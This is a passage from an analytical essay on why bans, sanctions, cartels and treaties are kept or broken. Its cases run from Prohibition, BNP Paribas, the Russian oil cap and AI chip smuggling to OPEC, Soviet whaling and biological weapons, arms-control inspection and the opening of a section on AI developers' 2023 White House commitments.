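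The lack of a jump at repeal could mean that the ban had stopped restraining drinkers by then. But repeal came during the Depression, when people had less to spend, and legal sellers had to pay taxes that bootleggers had avoided. The indirect measures also have weaknesses. Cirrhosis deaths fall soon after people drink less, because the liver recovers, but can take decades to rise when people drink more. Arrests depend on how strictly police treat drunks as well as how many there are.

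Miron was more skeptical in the later *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron 1999), which found that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. One explanation he considers is that prices didn't rise much because black-market sellers could avoid taxes and regulations cheaply.

Prices collected at the time by the economist Irving Fisher, a supporter of Prohibition, suggest the opposite. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports from them that beer prices rose by more than 700 percent and spirit prices by 270 percent. It argues that beer prices rose more because avoiding detection is the largest cost of selling an illegal product, and beer is bulkier than whiskey for the same amount of alcohol. If so, bans should be harder to enforce on goods that are small and valuable.

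### Who has to obey a trade sanction

Trade sanctions forbid dealings with a country, company or person, usually to put pressure on a government. They mostly bind companies, including exporters, shipping lines, insurers and banks, whereas a treaty binds the states that sign it. These companies give up the profit from the forbidden business, while any benefit goes to the country imposing the sanctions as a whole. Foreign banks can fall under American sanctions because payments in dollars usually pass through banks in the United States.

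The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces American economic sanctions. Banks do much of the monitoring by comparing the names in payment messages with official lists and blocking any matches. Investigators also use customs records, tips and confessions from companies, which OFAC encourages by reducing the penalty. War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, found that the share of cases that began with a confession grew during Donald Trump's first term. Companies may have become more willing to comply, or OFAC may have lacked the means to find breaches itself. OFAC took 62 enforcement actions in those four years. It took 153 in 2003 alone, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), a think tank.

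### What BNP Paribas gained and paid

From 2004 to 2012, the French bank BNP Paribas moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for US-sanctioned clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* describes how the bank hid these clients' involvement in the payments. A senior compliance officer warned colleagues in 2005 that the bank was circumventing the embargo on Sudan, and the bank's own lawyers told it that its conduct was illegal. Some Iranian business continued into 2012, nearly two years after the bank started an internal investigation and promised to cooperate.

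In 2014 BNP Paribas agreed to plead guilty and pay $8.97 billion, then the largest financial penalty in any criminal case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced for Conspiring to Violate International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. The plea agreement, *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A* (2014), set the fine at $140 million, twice the bank's gain, which implies a gain of about $70 million, or less than a cent for each dollar it moved. The other $8.83 billion was forfeiture, which prosecutors based on the money that had passed through the bank rather than on its profit.

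A bank that cared only about average profit would have complied if it put its chance of punishment above 50 percent, counting only the fine, or at 0.8 percent, counting the forfeiture as well. BNP Paribas must therefore have thought its chance of punishment was tiny, expected a much smaller penalty, or left the decision to people who wouldn't have to pay. The $70 million may also understate the gain, since the two sides agreed on that figure for the plea and may have left out the value of keeping old clients.

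For much of the period, the bank could reasonably have expected a smaller penalty. No global bank had previously agreed to plead guilty to sanctions violations on such a scale. Manhattan's district attorney had resolved six other major sanctions cases against banks since 2009, for about $3 billion in total. As part of the settlement, New York's financial regulator required 13 of the employees involved to leave, including the chief operating officer, and barred the business lines at fault from routing dollar payments through the bank's New York branch for a year.

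### Whether punishing violators changes trade

OFAC's approach resembles the cheapest policy in Becker's model, with few cases and some enormous penalties. Olson (2026) summarizes research by the political scientists Keith Preble and Bryan Early, who found that the office concentrates on large, well-known companies. They argue that each such case deters more than a case against a small violator. A big bank can pay a fine far beyond a skipper's wealth, so fines can be raised further to deter violations. But the argument also requires other companies to notice the penalty and change their behavior, which the research did not test directly.

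Trade figures provide a more direct test. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (Early and Peterson, 2022) compared American trade with sanctioned countries to OFAC's penalties from 2003 to 2015, and found that trade fell after enforcement actions. This is consistent with deterrence, but OFAC doesn't choose its cases at random. If it punishes more violators when a dispute with a country is getting worse, companies may be leaving that country anyway.

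Buyers in a sanctioned country can also turn to sellers elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates has been a close American military ally since 1994, yet Early's *Busted Sanctions* describes it as a leading center for trade with Iran since the United States first imposed sanctions on Iran. A trader in Dubai may not be breaking any local law, and he gains customers when American exporters obey the sanctions.

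Rerouting doesn't cancel out sanctions everywhere, though. Peterson studied goods with both civilian and military uses in *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* and found that other countries exported less of them to a target when the United States had imposed sanctions relevant to them. *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior* (Early and Peterson 2024) found that American penalties were also associated with lower trade between third countries and the targets.

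### Lawful business that companies drop

Sanctions also stop some legal trade. Suppose a bank earns $20,000 a year from a customer who lawfully sells medicine to a sanctioned country. If the bank sees a one-in-1,000 chance that the account involves a breach, and the penalty would be $100 million, the expected penalty is $100,000. The bank does better by closing the account, even though the business is almost certainly lawful. Researchers call this overcompliance or de-risking, and Early and Peterson attribute part of it to American enforcement.

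Overcompliance makes trade a poor measure of deterrence. A large fine may scare banks away from permitted sales of medicine while determined smugglers carry on, and the trade figures would still fall. Overcompliance also gives governments a reason to limit penalties, because beyond some point a larger fine mainly stops business they meant to allow.

Companies may also stay away after a government relaxes a ban. In the autumn of 2026, the US Treasury temporarily permitted some dealings in Russian diesel, including imports. One tanker loaded about 40,000 tons in October, waited off the American east coast in November and then left without unloading. *Tanker z ruskim dizlom obrnil, EU pred prepovedjo še povečuje uvoz plina*, a report by the Slovenian outlet 24ur, says that no cargo from the deal had reached the United States by early December and that banks were expected to be reluctant to finance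 such shipments. The governor of New Jersey had warned port operators that a separate federal import ban still applied. If she is right, the companies were avoiding a real breach rather than overcomplying.

### The cap on Russian oil

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments wanted to reduce its oil income while keeping its oil, about a tenth of the world's supply, on the market. Brooks and Harris write in *Europe is holding a scapegoat against Moscows shadowy fleet* that many analysts feared shutting out Russian oil would raise the price from about $75 a barrel to $200 or more. At $200, Russia would earn more than before even if its exports fell by half.

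The G7 countries and their allies tried to avoid creating this profit. From December 2022, they let their companies ship and insure Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. Western companies then owned about 70 percent of the ships carrying Russian oil, and nearly 90 percent of the ships used Western insurance.

A 700,000-barrel cargo sold at the market price earns an extra $7 million for every $10 that the price is above the cap. To earn this money, Russia needed ships that didn't depend on Western companies. Little-known holding companies began buying old tankers, often at inflated prices, and this "shadow fleet" grew by about seven ships a month, as Harris explains in *The one problem with Russia's shadow fleet Europe still hasn't addressed*. By 2025 it had about 940 ships, or 17 percent of the world's oil tankers, according to a New York Times estimate cited in 24 Kanal's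 *Санкційні обмеження*. The cap binds Western companies, so a ship that uses none of their services can carry oil sold above the cap without breaking it. Every Western shipowner could therefore comply while Russia sold most of its oil above the cap.

Western governments responded by putting individual tankers on sanctions lists. The Economist, cited by 24 Kanal, found that a tanker does 30 percent less work in the six months after the European Union lists it and 70 percent less after the United States does. Suppose an unlisted tanker would carry six cargoes of 700,000 barrels a year and sell each barrel at $10 above the cap, earning an extra $42 million. A 30 percent drop in work would reduce that to about $29 million, and a 70 percent drop to about $13 million. Many listed ships kept working. Ukrainian intelligence counted 123 tankers leaving Russian ports in November 2025, and 87 of them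 were already under sanctions, according to UNN's *In November, 92 vessels belonging to the core of the "shadow fleet"*.

Taking ships out of service also raised the reward for replacing them. The freight rate from the Baltic port of Primorsk to western India rose from about $25 a ton at the start of 2025 to more than $60 at the end of December, as Zaikova reports in *New Greek tankers join Russiaʼs shadow fleet for the first time*. For a cargo of 700,000 barrels, that adds about $3.4 million per voyage. Two Greek companies then sent new tankers to carry Russian oil. Such voyages are lawful if the oil sells below the price cap, and falling oil prices had made the owners less afraid of breaking it. They still risked losing their insurance, but thought the profit was worth it.

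The European Union lowered its cap to $47.60 in September 2025 and $44.10 in February 2026. A lower cap reduces what Russia can earn through Western ships but raises the gain from avoiding them. In February 2026, the EU also proposed banning Western maritime services for Russian oil altogether. Harris objected that Western-owned ships still made up 30 percent of tanker capacity in the Baltic, and that a ban would push this trade into the fleet that the cap doesn't cover.

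By October 2026, about 670 ships were under EU sanctions, according to 24 Kanal's *Європі загрожує катастрофа через "тіньовий флот" Росії*. European authorities had boarded six vessels in the preceding months, and African states had removed hundreds of ships from their registers at the EU's request. A tanker without a flag is easier to detain, and banks and insurers hesitate to deal with it.

Russia's income does not reliably show whether these measures worked. Brooks and Harris describe large windfalls for Russia after the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and oil prices jumped. Yet Russian tax revenue from oil and gas was 17 percent lower in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. 24 Kanal links the fall to supply disruptions, Ukrainian attacks on refineries and a stronger ruble, all of which would have reduced revenue even without a price cap.

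### How many AI chips reach China illegally

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025, it began requiring licenses for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China from April to July, according to a Financial Times investigation described in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Demand on the grey market seemed to weaken when the United States lifted the H20 restriction in July. This is consistent with the ban creating the profit, although smugglers were also selling newer chips that had just become available.

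Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of the country's AI computing power. One half of the model starts from alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other half multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by how much each one sells.

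The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that gets detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two alleged schemes also account for roughly 90 percent of the known total, so the estimate could change a lot if either allegation proved wrong.

Earlier estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of that model. Customs data offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how countries record goods in transit. The nonprofit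 C4ADS (2026) examined six months of government records and says its count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low.

### What a smuggler stands to gain and lose

Epoch AI lists one deal in which chips that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer were resold for $103 million, and another in which $180 million of chips were resold for $230 million. If the only other cost were the risk of losing the shipment, the first deal would be profitable on average as long as the chance of loss was below 51 percent, and the second below 22 percent. Authorities often discover a scheme only after the chips have arrived, so confiscation alone is a weak deterrent.

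Prison is a stronger deterrent. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that a California business owner, arrested in October 2026 in a case involving $300 million of servers, could face more than 20 years in prison. But a broker who would earn $5 million and sees a 2 percent chance of prison will refuse only if prison would be at least as bad for him as losing $250 million. Buyers and resellers in China face less risk because selling these chips is legal there.

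Prosecutors have charged eleven people since November 2025 in cases involving about $974 million of chips and servers, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis 2026). More than half of that value comes from one case over servers made by the American company Super Micro. In that case, a broker has pleaded guilty, a co-founder of the company denies the charges and a third defendant is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The company denies knowing about the scheme.

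The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, had $122 million for enforcement in the 2026 budget year. The alleged Super Micro scheme involved $2.5 billion of sales, about 20 times as much. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, asked Congress for $301 million for 2027, which would raise the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and the number of officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. In his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), he said his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

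Kessler also said that companies used to treat export penalties as "a cost of doing business". The bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and its administrative penalties in the first half of 2026 were already double those of 2025. But he was defending his own administration's record and asking for money, and the increase could just as easily reflect a few big cases as better enforcement. Two of the largest recent penalties, $252 million for Applied Materials and $95 million for Cadence, concerned chipmaking equipment and design software. Penalties like these may do little to deter a small reseller with few assets. Chips that report their location, which also feature in proposals to verify an AI pause, could raise the chance of catching such a reseller.

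In November 2026, the United States began requiring a license to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and extended the rules to foreign data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Renting computing power abroad had given Chinese companies a largely legal alternative to smuggled chips. Closing off that alternative may raise the price they are willing to pay smugglers.

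Legal sales can reduce demand for smuggled chips. According to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, on the same day that prosecutors revealed a major smuggling case. By the end of May 2026, the government had approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. That is almost twice the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. If the approved chips arrive, smugglers will have fewer customers, and compliance should improve even if penalties deter no one. However, the ban will also do less to limit China's computing power.

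## The record of cartels, treaties and moratoria

Members of a price cartel can't sue a member who cheats, and few treaties create a body that can punish a state. Companies and governments make such agreements anyway, and some last for decades. Because these agreements have to be self-enforcing, they are a natural test of the models of repeated dealings.

### How cartels end

A cartel raises prices by having each member sell less than it would like. The higher the price goes, the more a member can earn by secretly selling extra. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that this temptation would usually destroy cartels.

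*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed decades of studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many broke up within a year, others lasted between five and ten years, and a few lasted for decades. Cheating ended some, but more ended because high prices attracted new competitors or because the members couldn't agree on new terms when the market changed.

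*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow 2010) covers 81 international cartels convicted by American or European authorities since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. Almost 80 percent ended when antitrust authorities stepped in, and only six ended mainly because of cheating.

These figures cover only cartels that were caught, so the share ended by authorities is higher than it would be among all cartels. Cartels that collapsed within a few months probably left little evidence, and some successful ones may still be running undetected.

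Even when the authorities seem to have caught a cartel through good police work, a member may have defected by reporting it in exchange for lenient treatment. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble for fixing vitamin prices, told the authorities about a second cartel, in the feed additive methionine. That cartel had almost stopped affecting prices because Monsanto, a large producer, had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not report a third cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

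The cartels put a lot of effort into monitoring. Eighty percent exchanged figures on sales, production or prices, and some hired auditors or a Swiss trust company to collect them. A third also agreed in advance how to compensate members that sold less than their share, usually by having members that sold more than theirs buy from them.

Suppose a vitamin costs 6 a kilo to make and sells for 10. A company that sells 20 kilos more than its quota earns an extra 80. If it then has to buy 20 kilos at 10 from a cartel member that fell short, it pays 200 for goods it could have made for 120. This cancels the extra 80, so the cartel doesn't have to decide whether the company cheated or just had a good year.

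Cartels with such a scheme were significantly less likely to break up. Nearly all the cartels could threaten to retaliate against a cheat, but only 19 percent retaliated, and those were more likely to collapse. This fits the idea that threats work best when they don't have to be carried out. But a cartel with many quarrels will probably both retaliate more and end sooner, so the finding doesn't show that retaliation destroys cartels.

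The models also predict that impatient members will cheat. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were more likely to break up when a member was close to bankruptcy, but that market interest rates made no difference. Their larger study of more than 500 American cartels, *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015), found more breakups when real interest rates were high. Both studies link impatience to breakups, though their results on interest rates differ.

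### Oil quotas

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has set production quotas for its members since 1982. Because the members are sovereign states, no antitrust authority can break up the group and no court can enforce the quotas.

In 2014, the political scientist Jeff Colgan compared OPEC's oil production quotas with what its members produced. From 1982 to 2009, the group as a whole exceeded its quota 96 percent of the time, and the nine main members produced 10 percent more than their quotas on average. Changes in the quotas explained at most 1.8 percent of the month-to-month variation in those members' output.

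An agreement can be useful even if its members often breach it. If OPEC wants its members to produce 110 units of oil in total and expects them to exceed their quotas by 10 percent, it can set quotas that add up to 100. Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations makes this point and notes that Colgan accepts it. Levi found the weak link between changes in quotas and changes in output more persuasive than the breaches.

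Colgan's best test of what members would have produced without OPEC compares how fast 42 oil-producing states used up their reserves. OPEC members did so more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after he controlled for factors such as investment risk and oil wealth per person. This doesn't rule out a modest effect, and Colgan doesn't deny that Saudi Arabia may hold back oil on its own. His reply to the criticism, which Levi published in *Does OPEC Matter?*, was that there is no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel.

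OPEC now sets production targets with Russia and other producers as OPEC+, which has also tried compensation. Six members exceeded their targets by a combined average of 252,000 barrels a day from January 2024 to July 2025, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025). They promised to make up for it by producing less than their targets later. Such a promise is easier to break than a duty to buy a rival's unsold vitamins. S&P Global (2025) reported that members had not honored earlier compensation cuts. According to Gnana's *Four Opec+ producers plan to triple compensation cuts by June* (2026), four producers then pledged to raise these cuts from 267,000 barrels a day in December 2025 to 829,000 by June 2026.

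One of the four, the United Arab Emirates, left the group later in 2026 to pump more oil. Angola had left in 2024, and Iraq has warned that it may follow, according to The Straits Times' *OPEC+ set to keep oil output unchanged* (2026). Because a member that leaves can no longer breach its quota, departures can improve the group's compliance record while adding oil to the market.

### Managing lapses or punishing them

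International lawyers often say that almost all states keep almost all of their promises almost all of the time. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) broadly agree but deny that anyone could prove it. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption and give three reasons for it. Officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule instead of repeatedly reassessing whether it is worth following. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and they feel obliged to keep them.

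Chayes and Chayes, whose view scholars call the management school, hold that few lapses are deliberate. Some come from ambiguous wording, and others happen because a government can't do what it promised. A state that agrees to cut sulfur emissions has to change how its power plants run and what its drivers do. This takes laws, inspectors, money and time, so a state that is only slow can look as if it is in breach. Chayes and Chayes favor clearer rules, technical help and more openness, and they consider sanctions expensive, hard to organize and of doubtful use.

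Chayes and Chayes's own examples don't always fit their argument. A 1972 treaty on missile defenses required certain radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometers from the border, which was arguably allowed, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometers from the nearest border, which Chayes and Chayes accept was a violation. They mention speculation that the earlier radars were a test of American resolve. If so, the Soviet Union used the treaty's ambiguity to find out safely what the United States would tolerate.

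Downs and colleagues, who lead the enforcement school, reply that states comply because most treaties require little of them. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms agreement, let each side's arsenal grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues find deliberate cheating where treaties required more. Under the naval treaty of the 1920s, a Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, which is hard to blame on unclear wording.

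They also predict that enforcement will grow as an agreement deepens, and world trade rules fit this. Under the old rules, a country could block a ruling against itself. When governments agreed on deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made rulings and permission to retaliate nearly automatic.

Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged between three and thirty times the limit. A new agreement then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that it wouldn't mix with oil. The equipment was expensive, but compliance was almost perfect. An inspector in port can see a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, which supports the management school's emphasis on openness. But ports could also turn away or detain a ship without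 the right certificate, and each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000. Monitoring and penalties improved together, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

Downs and colleagues concede that some deep treaties had no formal enforcement. One was START, signed in 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40 percent. They suspect it looks deeper than it was, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and would probably have cut its forces anyway. They also accept that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

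Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deterrence. Chayes and Chayes write that a Soviet missile defense built in violation of the 1972 treaty would have provoked American hostility on every front. They present this as evidence that states take legal obligations seriously. But a state that complies because it fears such a reaction is deterred, even if the treaty contains no penalty.

### Whether signing changes anything

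In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons compared governments that had accepted a rule in the International Monetary Fund's treaty with governments that hadn't. Members that accept the rule promise not to restrict payments for everyday foreign trade, but they can belong to the fund for years before accepting it. Simmons found that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions, even allowing for their economic circumstances. She thought they were protecting their reputation with investors, particularly when neighboring countries also complied.

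Jana von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the governments that sign may be the ones that would have kept the rule anyway. Suppose 50 governments are comfortable with open payments and restrict them in 10 percent of years, while 50 others restrict them in 50 percent of years. Signing changes neither group's behavior, but the first group is much keener to sign, so signatories would restrict payments less often than non-signatories.

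| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that restrict payments in 10% of years | 40 | 10 |
| Governments that restrict payments in 50% of years | 10 | 40 |
| Average share of years with restrictions | 18% | 42% |

The signatories look much better behaved, even though the treaty has had no effect. Researchers could correct for this if they knew which governments were comfortable with open payments, but they can't observe some of the relevant facts, such as a government's private intentions. Von Stein used a statistical model that allows for these differences and found that signing had little effect of its own.

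Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year. They matched signatories with similar non-signatories and still found that signing reduced restrictions. Neither method settles the question, because matching only removes differences that researchers can measure, and von Stein's model relies on an assumption about how the hidden differences are distributed. Even if von Stein is right, the rule could be useful, because investors could treat a government's signature as evidence of its intentions, which they can't see directly.

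*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, combines 224 studies of treaties in many fields. Treaties on trade and finance consistently worked as intended, but those on the environment, human rights, war, security and the sea mostly didn't. An enforcement mechanism was the only feature negotiators could add that seemed able to make these treaties more effective.

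This supports Downs and colleagues, but states choose which treaties to enforce, and they may add penalties when they are already serious about a problem. The penalties would then get credit for results that came from the seriousness. Trade treaties are also naturally easier to enforce, since a country that loses exports can raise its own tariffs in return, whereas a government can't usefully answer torture abroad by torturing its own citizens. The synthesis also gives some support to the management school, because treaties that worked seemed to do so more by spreading norms among governments than through slow legal processes.

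Unlike averages over hundreds of treaties, individual cases can show why a particular party broke a rule, at least when the records eventually become public.

### Observers on whaling ships

In a footnote published in the spring of 1993, Chayes and Chayes wrote that members of the whaling convention had "complied fully" with its quotas. That November, the Russian scientist Alexei Yablokov revealed that the Soviet Union had been falsifying its catch reports.

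The Soviet Union owned its whaling fleets and secretly kept accurate figures alongside the false ones it sent to the International Whaling Commission, so ambiguous rules and an inability to comply can't explain its violations. For most of the period, the only inspectors on board were Soviet citizens. Other members of the commission had discussed putting foreign observers on the ships since the 1950s, but disputes delayed the plan until 1972.

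Research by Yulia Ivashchenko, Phillip Clapham and others, based on secret reports and the memories of people who were on board, found that most illegal Soviet whaling stopped once international observers arrived, though some violations continued. The International Whaling Commission still couldn't fine anyone, but foreigners could now see the whales being hauled aboard.

The case therefore counts against the view that breaches are rarely deliberate, but it supports the management school's claim that openness can deter breaches without formal sanctions. The change in 1972 is good evidence that observers helped, but some of the fall in illegal catches would have happened without them, because the fleets had already killed most of the whales worth breaking the rules for, including about 25,000 humpbacks in two Antarctic seasons around 1960. The observers on Soviet ships were often Japanese,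 and Soviet observers sailed with the Japanese fleet, so each side also had a reason to overlook the other's violations.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

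The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, so it had to change little to comply with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its program, partly through a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a program that employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and the treaty provided for no inspections that could have shown otherwise.

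In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible. After the Soviet Union fell, Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and the team concluded that the meat story was false.

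Outsiders learned how large the program was only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the program existed in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. If the payoffs are the same as those of the two fishing fleets, a party gains from a breach that goes unanswered for 17 years when its yearly discount factor is below 0.96.

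It also isn't obvious how the United States would have responded to a violation. It didn't want to rebuild weapons that it considered of little use, so it couldn't easily threaten to respond in kind. The Soviet program is what the enforcement school would expect under a deep rule with neither monitoring nor a believable threat of response. Because both were missing from the start, we can't tell from this case which absence mattered more.

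### A banned gas over eastern China

The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, by 2010. Factories had used it to make insulating foam. For a few years its concentration in the air fell at a steady rate, as expected.

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half since 2012. The slowdown implied extra emissions of roughly 13,000 tons a year, an increase of about a quarter. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. A team led by Matthew Rigby used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei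 provinces.

The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase.

The management school explains this case well. There is no sign that the Chinese government decided to break the treaty. Companies broke the treaty's rules, and the government either hadn't noticed or hadn't tried hard enough to find them. When other countries published the evidence, the government acted without facing any trade sanctions. But the factories stopped because of raids and the threat of punishment, so the case also shows deterrence working within a state that was able to enforce its laws.

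The CFC-11 ban was an easy case for enforcement in other ways. Legal substitutes existed, so companies that broke the ban saved only the difference in price. CFC-11 also spreads around the world and stays in the air for decades, so a monitoring station on a Hawaiian mountain can detect illegal emissions from Shandong. Even so, the first public report came about five years after emissions rose. Scientists could trace part of the increase to eastern China only because there were stations nearby. Large parts of the world have none, and nobody has firmly located the source of the rest.

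### A fishing ground that stayed closed

A moratorium is an agreed halt to an activity, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. One moratorium that has held covers the Donut Hole, an area of international waters in the middle of the Bering Sea, surrounded by American and Russian waters. Fleets from several countries fished there for pollock in the 1980s. The catch peaked at about 1.4 million tons in 1989 and had fallen to about 10,000 tons by 1992.

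China, Japan, South Korea, Poland, Russia and the United States suspended pollock fishing in the international waters of the central Bering Sea in 1993. The following year they signed a convention that allows fishing to resume if the pollock stock in the surrounding basin recovers to 1.67 million tons. The stock has never come close to that level, and commercial fishing had not resumed three decades later.

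The main reason is probably that there was almost nothing left to catch. A captain who broke the rule would have burned a lot of fuel for a few fish, so the moratorium was shallow from the start. Closing the area in 1985, when it was full of pollock, would have required the same six countries to give up a valuable catch, and they didn't agree to do so.

The convention has other strengths that would matter if the fish came back. Only six parties had to agree, and they included every country with a large fleet in the area. Any ship that fished there would have to carry an observer and a satellite transmitter and let officials from the other parties board it. The United States and Russia control the much richer waters around the hole, which gives foreign fleets a reason to stay on good terms with them. Because the parties set the condition for reopening in advance, they don't have to argue every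 year about whether the emergency is over. The long closure is weak evidence that any of these features work, since the stock has never recovered enough to test them.

### When inspection helps an attacker

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because monitoring can expose them to attack. An army that lets foreigners count its missiles also shows them where the missiles are. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to reassure the other side, but not so much that the other side could use what it learns to attack. Fishing agreements have less of this problem, because a fleet loses little by letting a foreign observer count its fish.

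Suppose a state would gain 10 from an arms agreement compared with an arms race. Its rival will sign only if inspections would catch at least 60 percent of breaches. But inspections also reveal military secrets, and the harm to the state rises in proportion to the share of breaches they would catch, reaching 20 if they would catch every one. The state can accept a rate of at most 50 percent, so there is no agreement, even though both sides would prefer one and neither intends to cheat. If a new technology reduced the maximum harm from 20 to 15, the state could accept a rate of up to 67 percent, and an agreement would become possible.

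Harsher penalties can't fully solve this problem. They might persuade the rival to accept less monitoring, because a smaller chance of detection would still deter a breach. But the rival also wants to know about a breach in time to defend itself, and a penalty doesn't help with that.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but kept obstructing the inspectors who came to confirm it. Its leaders feared that the United States would use the inspections to find targets, and in 1998 American and British aircraft did bomb security sites that inspectors had studied. Coe and Vaynman's explanation, that this fear led Iraq to obstruct the inspectors, fits these events, but Saddam Hussein later told American interrogators that he had wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had such weapons. Either motive would have made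 him obstruct the inspectors even after most of the weapons were gone, so the obstruction looked like evidence of a breach that had mostly ended.

The same concern helped keep inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that inspections would probably miss a secret program and would expose American biodefense research and trade secrets.

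Governments have sometimes avoided the need for on-site inspections by limiting only what they can count from a distance. The American and Soviet agreements of the 1970s restricted missile launchers, partly because satellites could photograph silos. The photographs couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried, and the first agreement, in 1972, didn't limit warheads. Both countries stayed within their launcher limits and fitted more warheads to their missiles.

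## The record of AI developers' promises to hold back

Unlike a state bound by an arms treaty, an AI developer can usually rewrite its safety promises by itself. Since 2023, the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have promised to test and protect their models. Some have also promised to stop developing a model if it becomes too dangerous.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

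In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, reporting what the models could and couldn't do, and protecting the models' weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

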